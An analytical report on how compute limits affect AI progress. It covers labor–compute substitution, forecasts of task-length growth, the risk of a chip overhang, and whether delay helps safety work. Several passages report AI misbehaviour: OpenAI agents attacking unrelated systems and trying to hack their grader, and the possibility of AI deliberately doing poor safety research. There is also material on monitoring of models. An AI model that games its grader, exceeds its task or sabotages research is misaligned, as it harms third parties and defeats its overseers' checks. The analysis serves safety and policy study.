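To show the problem, the reader imagined an AI company with all of today's chips but only one employee, a slow thinker called Bob. Under the same formula, with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up Bob's work less than sixfold. This is absurd, since real labs already progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would. The reader added that compute for experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, and research labor by perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, labor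 should have become the bottleneck long ago, and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their money on compute, which they aren't.

Davidson accepted this as further evidence that ρ is above −0.2, at least when K stands for raw compute. But he defended the assumption about the present, arguing that neither input can be close to useless when labs pay enormous salaries for top researchers and those researchers keep asking for more chips.

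Lab spending offers a rough check on the assumption of equal weights. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on each input should match how much that input contributes at the margin. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would put α at about 0.59. That is close to the assumed 0.5, but with ρ at −0.2 even this modest difference lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 14.

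### What do the labs' budgets reveal about ρ?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well labor and compute substitute for each other in AI research. They collected data on wages, headcount, compute and chip rental prices at DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

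Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages. Compute and labor are substitutes (ρ is positive) if a lab responds by increasing its compute per employee by more than 10%, and complements (ρ is negative) if the increase is smaller. Economists call the size of this response the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ).

Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis in two ways:

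| What K stands for | Estimated σ | Implied ρ | What it means for a lab with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | About 0.6 | AI labor can replace compute, so there is no ceiling |
| Number of experiments as large as a frontier training run | −0.10, in effect zero | Strongly negative | Extra labor adds almost nothing |

The answers are opposite because the price of K fell under one measure and rose under the other. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and labs bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose, which is a sign that compute and labor are substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, labs appear to have spent a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't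 do without it.

There are good reasons to distrust both results. No one had data on each lab's research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They counted frontier-sized experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so this assumption kept the number constant. They warn that this could make the frontier-experiment estimate badly wrong. The assumption also guarantees that training compute explains nearly all the variation in the data, which leaves little for prices to explain.

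The result for raw compute is fragile too. σ stays well above 1 in most of the paper's robustness checks, but it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is within Davidson's range and would put the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's pace.

The study does more to explain the disagreement than to settle it. Limited compute would slow progress only a little if labs can learn what they need from small experiments, but a great deal if they have to test ideas near full scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but some techniques, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale.

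### Has AI sped up AI research in 2026?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found evidence that AI progress is accelerating. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with an average of about six and a half months from 2019 to 2025.

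A software feedback loop would produce faster growth in time horizons, but compute was also growing quickly. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for only 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. Labs were also moving more of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks and learn from their successes. This shift could speed up progress for a few years without any feedback loop, but the boost would fade once reinforcement learning took up a large part of the compute budget.

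Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development that Claude led, with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The company divided its work into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. Rating errors alone can't easily explain such a large rise. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how fast research moves, because a lab that automated a quarter of its work could still be waiting for the same experiments to finish.

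In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to use such figures to test whether AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to continue. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold.

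That falls short of the 15% threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the returns to research are 1. If they were 1.9, which is Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and 9% would be enough. The gain per point also seems to be rising, since recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

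AI may be starting to save compute as well as labor. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, and in April 2026 a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. A lab that chooses its experiments better needs fewer of them, which is one of the ways Davidson expects labor to replace compute. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. That share presumably started very low, but OpenAI probably wouldn't take scarce chips away from experiments unless the assistants were useful enough to justify it.

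Google DeepMind's experience suggests the opposite. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. If the company with the most compute still needed more of it to beat its own trend, compute was probably limiting progress at its rivals too.

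A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (2026). Both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal and still only keep progress on its earlier trend. But the October report is better evidence on speed, because it relies on a measured trend.

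Based on the 2026 evidence, AI was likely speeding up parts of AI research, but the feedback loop of AI improving AI was unlikely to be able to sustain itself yet. We can infer much less from this evidence about how the loop would behave on fixed hardware, because every frontier lab's compute was still growing quickly. If that growth slows after 2028, labs will find out how much they can improve AI through better software alone.

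## How much delay does less computing power cause?

Less compute can mean that a lab's supply grows more slowly, stops growing or shrinks. Researchers have modeled all of these cases, and their estimates of the delay range from months to decades.

### If compute grows more slowly

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models (the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate) doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that if compute growth halves, growth in time horizons halves too.

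In their model, the time horizon H depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve according to a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute a lab spends on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how fast new ideas get harder to find. The equation leaves out research labor, so it rules out a software feedback loop by assumption.

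Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve too slowly, this ratio rises and growth picks up. If they improve too fast, ideas get harder faster than the lab adds compute, and growth falls back. The ratio is stable only when E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

In the long run, then, algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only because the lab keeps adding compute. Suppose training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, and each 1% of extra effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ percent. Then

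growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

If γ, λ and β are constant, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Both rates are logarithmic, so halving a rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues infer from years of steady growth in both time horizons and compute that γ is constant. But two quantities that grow steadily will look proportional whether or not one causes the other, so they tested the rule separately on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms but differ in training compute. If the rule is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

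Ten times the training compute made the tasks that models could complete about 2.8 times as long, a slope of about 0.45 on logarithmic scales. This relationship roughly held over a 10,000-fold range of compute. After allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation. Task length grew more slowly at the top of the range, perhaps because Meta trained its largest Llama model on the same text as the smaller ones. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

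Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and there is some evidence that the true relationship bends downward. A downward-bending curve fits slightly better than a straight line. If the relationship bends, slower compute growth causes longer delays. In their forecast, the delay in reaching tasks that take a human a week rises from two years to seven.

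The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, as The Information reported them in 2025. Compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, models succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

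### Does the rule still fit in 2026?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from, although compute was not growing twice as fast. *METR time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that two years at roughly this pace would make time horizons ten times longer than the old trend would have. Labs would have gained about two years of progress without increasing their compute spending any faster.

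One possible explanation is that AI had started to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week study of the company, concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The size of the speed-up also depends on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1x to 2.9x, and a speed-up of 1.4x when METR included other labs' models.

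Tadepalli (2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*) argues that the 80% figure leaves out research compute. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli treats software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, a lab needs 3.5 times the labor to double its pace with fixed compute, but only twice the labor if it also doubles its compute. Accounting for research compute cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

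Extra experiments alone can't make the proportional rule hold, though. Whitfill and colleagues put λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. At that value, a lab whose experiment compute was growing fourfold a year would have to increase that growth to about 70-fold a year to double the growth of its time horizons. A lab might manage that for a few months by taking chips from other work, but not for years.

Something other than compute must therefore have contributed, perhaps AI labor or the shift toward reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily and reinforcement learning works well. Part of the speed-up may be limited to such tasks, and it may fade.

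#### From 27 hours to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, so models need about 2.6 more doublings to get from 27-hour tasks to month-long ones. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months. If compute growth halves and the rule holds exactly, each doubling takes 7.2 months and the total is about 19 months.

Growth in research labor partly offsets slower growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if OpenAI's staff keeps growing by 60% a year, halving compute growth would cut growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Their calculation doesn't count research done by AI. If AI made total research labor grow as fast as compute has been growing, the same formula gives a cut of only about a third.

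| What happens | Cut in growth of task length | Doubling time | Time to reach month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | None | 3.6 months | 9.5 months |
| Compute growth halves, research labor grows as fast as compute used to | 34% | 5.4 months | 14 months |
| Compute growth halves, human staff grows 60% a year | 45% | 6.5 months | 17 months |
| Compute growth halves, only compute matters | 50% | 7.2 months | 19 months |

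The 14-month figure is probably based on too optimistic an estimate of AI labor, because AI systems that do research also run on chips, and a chip shortage would slow the growth in their numbers.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the starting point is uncertain, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would move the 9.5 months by about four months in either direction.

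The main slowdown in compute may not come until after 2028. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months until the end of that year, they would pass 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The slowdown would then come too late to delay AI's ability to do month-long or year-long tasks, but it could still greatly slow later progress. If growth in compute fell from 200% a year to 36%, the rule implies that the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 13.

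### If compute stops growing

Taken literally, the proportional rule implies that if compute stopped growing, progress would gradually slow and eventually stop. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been getting 3.5 times as efficient each year. If compute froze and β were 1, their equation would give a 2.3-fold efficiency gain in the first year, 1.4-fold in the third and 1.1-fold in the tenth.

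The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI takeoff from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes human and AI labor as well as compute. The table shows what happened in one set of runs when growth in both training and experiment compute stopped on different dates:

| Compute growth stops | AI can take over a lab's coding | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
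| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

With a stop in 2027, automated coding takes about 12 years to arrive instead of three, so progress runs at a quarter of its normal speed. Roughly half of normal progress comes from larger training runs, and that half disappears. The other half comes from software improvements, which also slow down. The model's developers estimate from interviews and surveys that ten times the experiment compute would make research 2.5 times as productive, while 100 times as many coders would only double or triple its productivity. Since labs have been adding compute quickly, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute. Without that added compute, software progress gradually falls toward 30% of its normal pace and averages about half over the 12 years.

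A stop in 2029 delays automated coding by only about a year, because by then the lab has two more years of new chips and is already close to automating coding. It still triples the length of the takeoff. The real difference in takeoff length is probably somewhat larger, since the model doesn't include AI speeding up the design of better chips, which would shorten the takeoff when nothing holds hardware back.

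### If a lab loses 90% of its compute

Unlike a shortage, a war or an international agreement could take away working chips. One estimate, based on the AI Futures Model, is that a tenfold cut in a lab's research compute would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This assumes that the lab cuts compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs in the same proportion.

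The slowdown is less than tenfold because the lab keeps its best model and its software. Right after the cut, capability grows at a tenth of its earlier pace because the lab can do only a tenth as much training. Software research slows less, perhaps fourfold. Software therefore improves faster than capability for a while, so each hour of training achieves more and progress partly recovers.

We can find where the slowdown settles by comparing the lab with an identical one that kept all its chips, at the moment each reaches the same level of capability. The size of the cut is k, and the resulting slowdown is N. The lab with fewer chips took longer to get there, so its software is better by a factor q.

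Training adds capability in proportion to compute times software efficiency. The smaller lab has 1/k of the compute and q times the efficiency, so its capability grows more slowly by a factor of k/q. Its software also improves more slowly, by a factor of s × q^β, because its research effort is lower by a factor of s and its software is already better, which makes further improvements harder to find by a factor of q^β.

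Once growth settles, capability and software grow at the same rate, so the two slowdowns are equal:

N = k/q = s × q^β

Replacing q with k/N and solving for N gives

N = (s × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

With k = 10, s = 4 and β = 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The table shows the slowdown from a tenfold cut for other values. In this model β equals 1/r, where r measures the returns to software research.

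| β | Equivalent r | s = 2.5 | s = 4 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 8.4 |

If ideas barely get harder to find (β near zero), the slowdown is only s, because software makes up for much of the missing hardware. If they get harder to find at a very fast rate, software can't compensate and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten.

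The surveys behind the AI Futures Model imply an s of about 2.5 today. It should be higher during takeoff, when labs have plenty of AI labor and are limited mainly by how many experiments they can run. In simulations of a cut in computing power two years before automated coding, the median slowdown was about five.

The estimate probably understates the slowdown in one respect, because it treats AI development as a single training run that never restarts. A lab that needs a new architecture may have to retrain from scratch on a tenth of the chips. But a lab could reduce the slowdown by cutting its least useful work first instead of cutting everything equally.

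The sixfold figure compares the lab with one whose compute has stopped growing, not one that keeps buying chips. Stopping that growth already causes a long delay. In the AI Futures run that stopped it in 2029, takeoff lasted 4 years instead of 1.3. If the lab also lost 90% of its chips, making takeoff six times longer, it would last 24 years. This estimate is crude because it multiplies results from two versions of the model, but it shows that the delay is much larger when measured against ordinary growth.

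A cut in computing power also causes a longer delay if it comes early. A reader who modeled military strikes with similar assumptions about software found that destroying 90% of the leading lab's compute and attacking the supply chain would delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years. The delay was only six months if the strike came shortly before the lab would have finished training.

### Could a compute overhang cancel the delay?

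In these models, the missing compute stays missing. But if chips pile up while a limit is in force, progress could jump when it ends. Philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a reason takeoff might be fast. If someone found the right algorithm when powerful hardware was already plentiful, the new system could improve rapidly by running on more of it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes a project growing by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware.

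*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* replies that developers would already be running any promising AI on about as much hardware as they could get. The market in 2026 supports this reply. Labs were competing for every chip, and the idle ones amounted to only two or three months of growth. But the top five labs together used less than half of the world's compute, so the average one could in principle have increased its compute more than tenfold by taking over everyone else's chips.

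#### OpenAI's case for moving early

In 2023 OpenAI used the idea to argue for building advanced AI soon. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI generally smarter than humans, says short timelines are more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang" (quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* develops the argument further, arguing that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, that a ban on large training runs would enlarge it, and that time during takeoff is more valuable for safety than time before it.

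One reader objected that labs in 2023 were nowhere near their spending limits, so if AGI had arrived then, they could have expanded its hardware enormously within a few years. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that investing more makes takeoff significantly faster if investment still has room to grow when takeoff starts, but that investing earlier doesn't change how fast takeoff can get if investment is already at its maximum by then. The growth of compute since 2023 shows that investment had a lot of room to grow.

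Critics also point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later sought funding for more chip production, which would make an overhang larger. For this reason, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the argument an excuse in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* Altman's fundraising is a good reason to doubt that the argument guided OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

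#### Has this happened with other technologies?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good examples of overhang. An example would need an outside event, such as a war or a ban, that stopped progress while an important input kept improving, and then a rapid return to the old trend.

The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend. World War II interrupted record attempts in 1939, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite get back to the prewar trend.

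This is moderately good evidence against assuming a full rebound, although few of the technologies had an input that improved as fast as AI chips do. AI Impacts suggests several reasons for the lack of examples, which are also relevant to AI. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that might stay restricted. And a ban on AI development would reduce demand for AI chips, so chipmakers would invest less in improving them.

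*Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that labs would need time to use up an overhang, because they would have to build the infrastructure for larger training runs and solve problems one after another. Researchers would have less time to study powerful systems only if this catch-up were faster than the takeoff that would have happened otherwise.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute would lead to a rebound only if labs can catch up quickly and the limit either ends suddenly or is easy to evade. A lab that hasn't trained a model of intermediate size will probably make worse use of ten times as much compute. The rebound argument doesn't apply to measures that only make compute more expensive.

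### When would the delay disappear?

Suppose a limit holds a lab's compute constant for three years, capability depends only on compute, and the lab can use any stored chips as soon as the limit ends. The delay to a dangerous level of capability then depends on how much the available hardware grows in the meantime, and on how far away the level was at the start:

| Growth of available hardware during the limit | Delay if the level was 2 years away | Delay if it was 6 years away |
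|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 3 years |
| Half the usual pace | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| The usual pace | 1 year | None |

Stored chips cancel the whole delay only if hardware grows at its usual pace and the limit ends before the lab would have reached the dangerous level without it. If the level was two years away, a year of delay remains, but the lab jumps past the level when the limit ends, with no intermediate systems to learn from.

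A chip shortage is close to the top row, although better chips and new factories still add some compute. If the available compute grows by 36% a year instead of tripling, it grows at 28% of the usual pace on a logarithmic scale, so each year of shortage still causes a delay of nearly nine months. To cancel the delay after two such years, chipmakers would have to supply almost five times as much compute on top of the usual growth. They would need to open a great many fabs at once, which is unlikely because they are cautious about investing.

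Better software could build up during a shortage too, but the formula for the tenfold cut suggests that this effect is small compared with the sixfold slowdown. With k = 10 and N = 6.3, the lab's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been at the same level of capability. If the lab got its old chips back, it would at first progress 1.6 times as fast as a lab that had never lost them.

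The danger is much greater if a rule restricts AI development while companies keep buying chips to serve customers. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 processors but could run it on about eight, so a cap on training alone would leave enough hardware to run very many copies.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal between the US and China, would deliberately allow such a buildup. It would pause software progress around 2030 while letting total compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares these chips to fuel waiting for a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes takeoff about five times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year could last two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or a day if it collapsed in 2040.

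The figure for 2040 is very speculative because it applies an estimate for one tenfold change four times. But even the 2033 figure would more than cancel the benefit of a three-year delay for anyone who needed time during takeoff itself. Such a deal could also collapse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites an estimated chance of about 50% that it would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

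The same post defends the buildup on the grounds that chips are easier to guard than algorithms, which could leak to secret projects. Extra compute would also let developers use safer methods that require more computing power. Forethought accepts these advantages but leans toward limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that turned out to be safer, but they would find it very hard to get existing chips and factories destroyed.

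## Is the extra time useful?

A delay makes AI safer only if people use it to finish work that would otherwise come too late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. He now believes that one or two more years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent them on alignment.

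How much a compute shortage helps depends on what is holding the safety work back:

| What limits the work | Examples | Effect of a compute shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Laws, treaties, training people, watching deployed systems | More gets done before dangerous AI arrives |
| Access to advanced models | Studying how a new model cheats or deceives | Starts later, but researchers may have longer with each model |
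| Compute | Large experiments, monitoring, AI systems that do safety research | About the same gets done, or less |

### Laws, treaties and trained people

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Commission could not evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access or fine their providers until August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). That was more than five years after the proposal and more than two years after adoption.

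Slower AI progress helps lawmakers. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR measured in 2026, it grows about 100-fold in the two years a law might take to come into force. If slower compute growth halves that pace, task length grows tenfold, and the law is more likely to fit the systems it covers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes other delays that even superintelligent help might not shorten much. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution. Political terms usually last for years, so voters get few chances to change who is in charge during a takeoff. Officials also need time to learn enough about AI to make good decisions once it is moving fast. *We're not ready* argues that sufficient information security could also take years to build.

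Slower progress might also reduce the pressure to act, because people find it hard to agree that something serious is happening when each advance is modest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, so governments that want such a trigger don't have long to agree on one.

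### Research that has to wait for better models

Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. Even the models of 2023 couldn't seriously deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Researchers could not have observed this in a 2023 model. A shortage that kept labs at the 2023 level would have given researchers three more years but little to learn from.

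Once capable models exist, slower progress helps this kind of research. Suppose a team needs six months to understand how a new model misbehaves. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, the newest models will be able to do tasks 3.2 times as long by the time the team finishes. If it doubles every 13 months, as it might if compute grew by only 36% a year, they will be able to do tasks only 1.4 times as long, and the team's findings are more likely to apply to them.

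Researchers also choose projects based on how much time they expect to have. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full explanation has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text works well enough to use in monitoring. But the 18-month limit also suggests that the team doesn't want to count on having longer. If it could rely on five more years, some slower and more ambitious projects would be worth starting. An unexpected delay is less useful for such projects, because nobody will have started them.

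### Research that needs chips

OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its strongest models while they train or work with tools, and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that this uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. At that rate, a lab with a fixed number of chips would have to give up a sixth of its work to monitor the rest. That is a lot to give up during a shortage, when customers would pay well for the same chips.

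Safety experiments compete with products and capabilities research in the same way. As a simple example, suppose a dangerous level of AI arrives after a lab has spent 180 units of compute on capabilities, and the lab spends the rest on safety:

| Lab's compute per year | Share spent on safety | Years until the dangerous level | Safety compute used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2 | 20 |
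| 50 | 10% | 4 | 20 |
| 50 | 5% | 3.8 | 9.5 |

Halving the lab's compute doubles the time before the danger arrives but doesn't let the lab run any more safety experiments in total. If the lab also halves the share of compute it spends on safety, perhaps to protect its products, it has almost twice the time but can run less than half as many experiments. Under the estimate that a tenfold cut in compute makes takeoff only about six times slower, total safety compute would fall by 40% even if safety's share stayed the same. More efficient software could make up for much of that loss.

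Labs publish too little about how they divide their compute to show whether the share for safety work falls in a shortage. After its agents carried out attacks, OpenAI had to move research onto more secure systems. A significant number of projects had to wait, and the company gave priority to safety and alignment work. This is evidence that safety doesn't always get the lowest priority when capacity is short, but a serious incident had just put OpenAI under unusual pressure that an ordinary chip shortage wouldn't create.

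Figures on staff are also sparse. When OpenAI's o1 models were new, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that about 100 people there worked only on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*.

### Is time worth more once takeoff begins?

AI that can do research can also do safety research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 20 million human researchers. If the company gave 1% of that capacity to safety, AI systems would do as much work in one day as 100 people do in about eight years. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, a month during takeoff could produce more safety research than years of work beforehand.

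This assumes that people can trust the results. A misaligned AI might deliberately do poor safety research, and humans would still need time to check its work. Many of the experiments would also need chips. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans for using AI this way nebulous. Even with such help, the group doesn't expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two.

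Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favors extra time that comes late, after AGI has been built. Before then, researchers can study only its predecessors, so safety improves at a moderate pace. Once they have the system, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. In some of them, it is worth speeding up AGI development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

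On this view, the shortages of 2026 came too early to help much. The slower growth in compute likely after 2028 could be better timed. If AI can already do most research by then, scarce chips would lengthen the takeoff instead of postponing it. They would help much less if a software feedback loop had taken off before the slowdown began.

#### The case for early time

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that some problems will arise before superintelligence can help solve them. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or company, and might then control later systems too. Some solutions also work only if they are adopted in advance. The US and China could agree now that whoever wins the race will share power, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but the winner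 would have no reason to agree afterwards.

AI researchers also have more influence now than they will have later. They can refuse to work for reckless companies, but refusing will have much less effect once AI does their jobs.

These are reasons to prepare early, which is different from delaying AI early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* even suggests bringing the start of the intelligence explosion forward, to spread change over more years and lower its peak rate. If developers found more of the available software improvements now, fewer would remain for a later feedback loop to add before it reached the limits on compute.

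Extra time late in AI development may also be available only to those who prepared for it earlier. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A longer pause at that stage would require rivals to stop too, and governments can't negotiate and verify an agreement to pause in a few weeks.

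The AI Futures Project therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal. Its July proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay is much longer than is usually optimal in Bostrom's model, partly because Bostrom gives great weight to what people lose by waiting.

### What does waiting cost?

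About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse aging, each year of delay might lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without treatment.

The basic model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, an annual death rate m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch they would have 1,400 years, a death rate m₁ of 1/1,400. A failed launch kills everyone, with a probability p that falls at a rate r as safety research advances. Each year of waiting lowers the risk but exposes people to another year of today's death rate. Waiting increases life expectancy as long as

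p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table applies this formula to different rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to stop waiting | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

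Waits are short when safety research moves very fast, because most of the work is soon done. When it barely moves, waiting achieves little, and people keep dying in the meantime. A shortage that left safety researchers without chips or new models to study could push the world toward this second case, shown in the top row.

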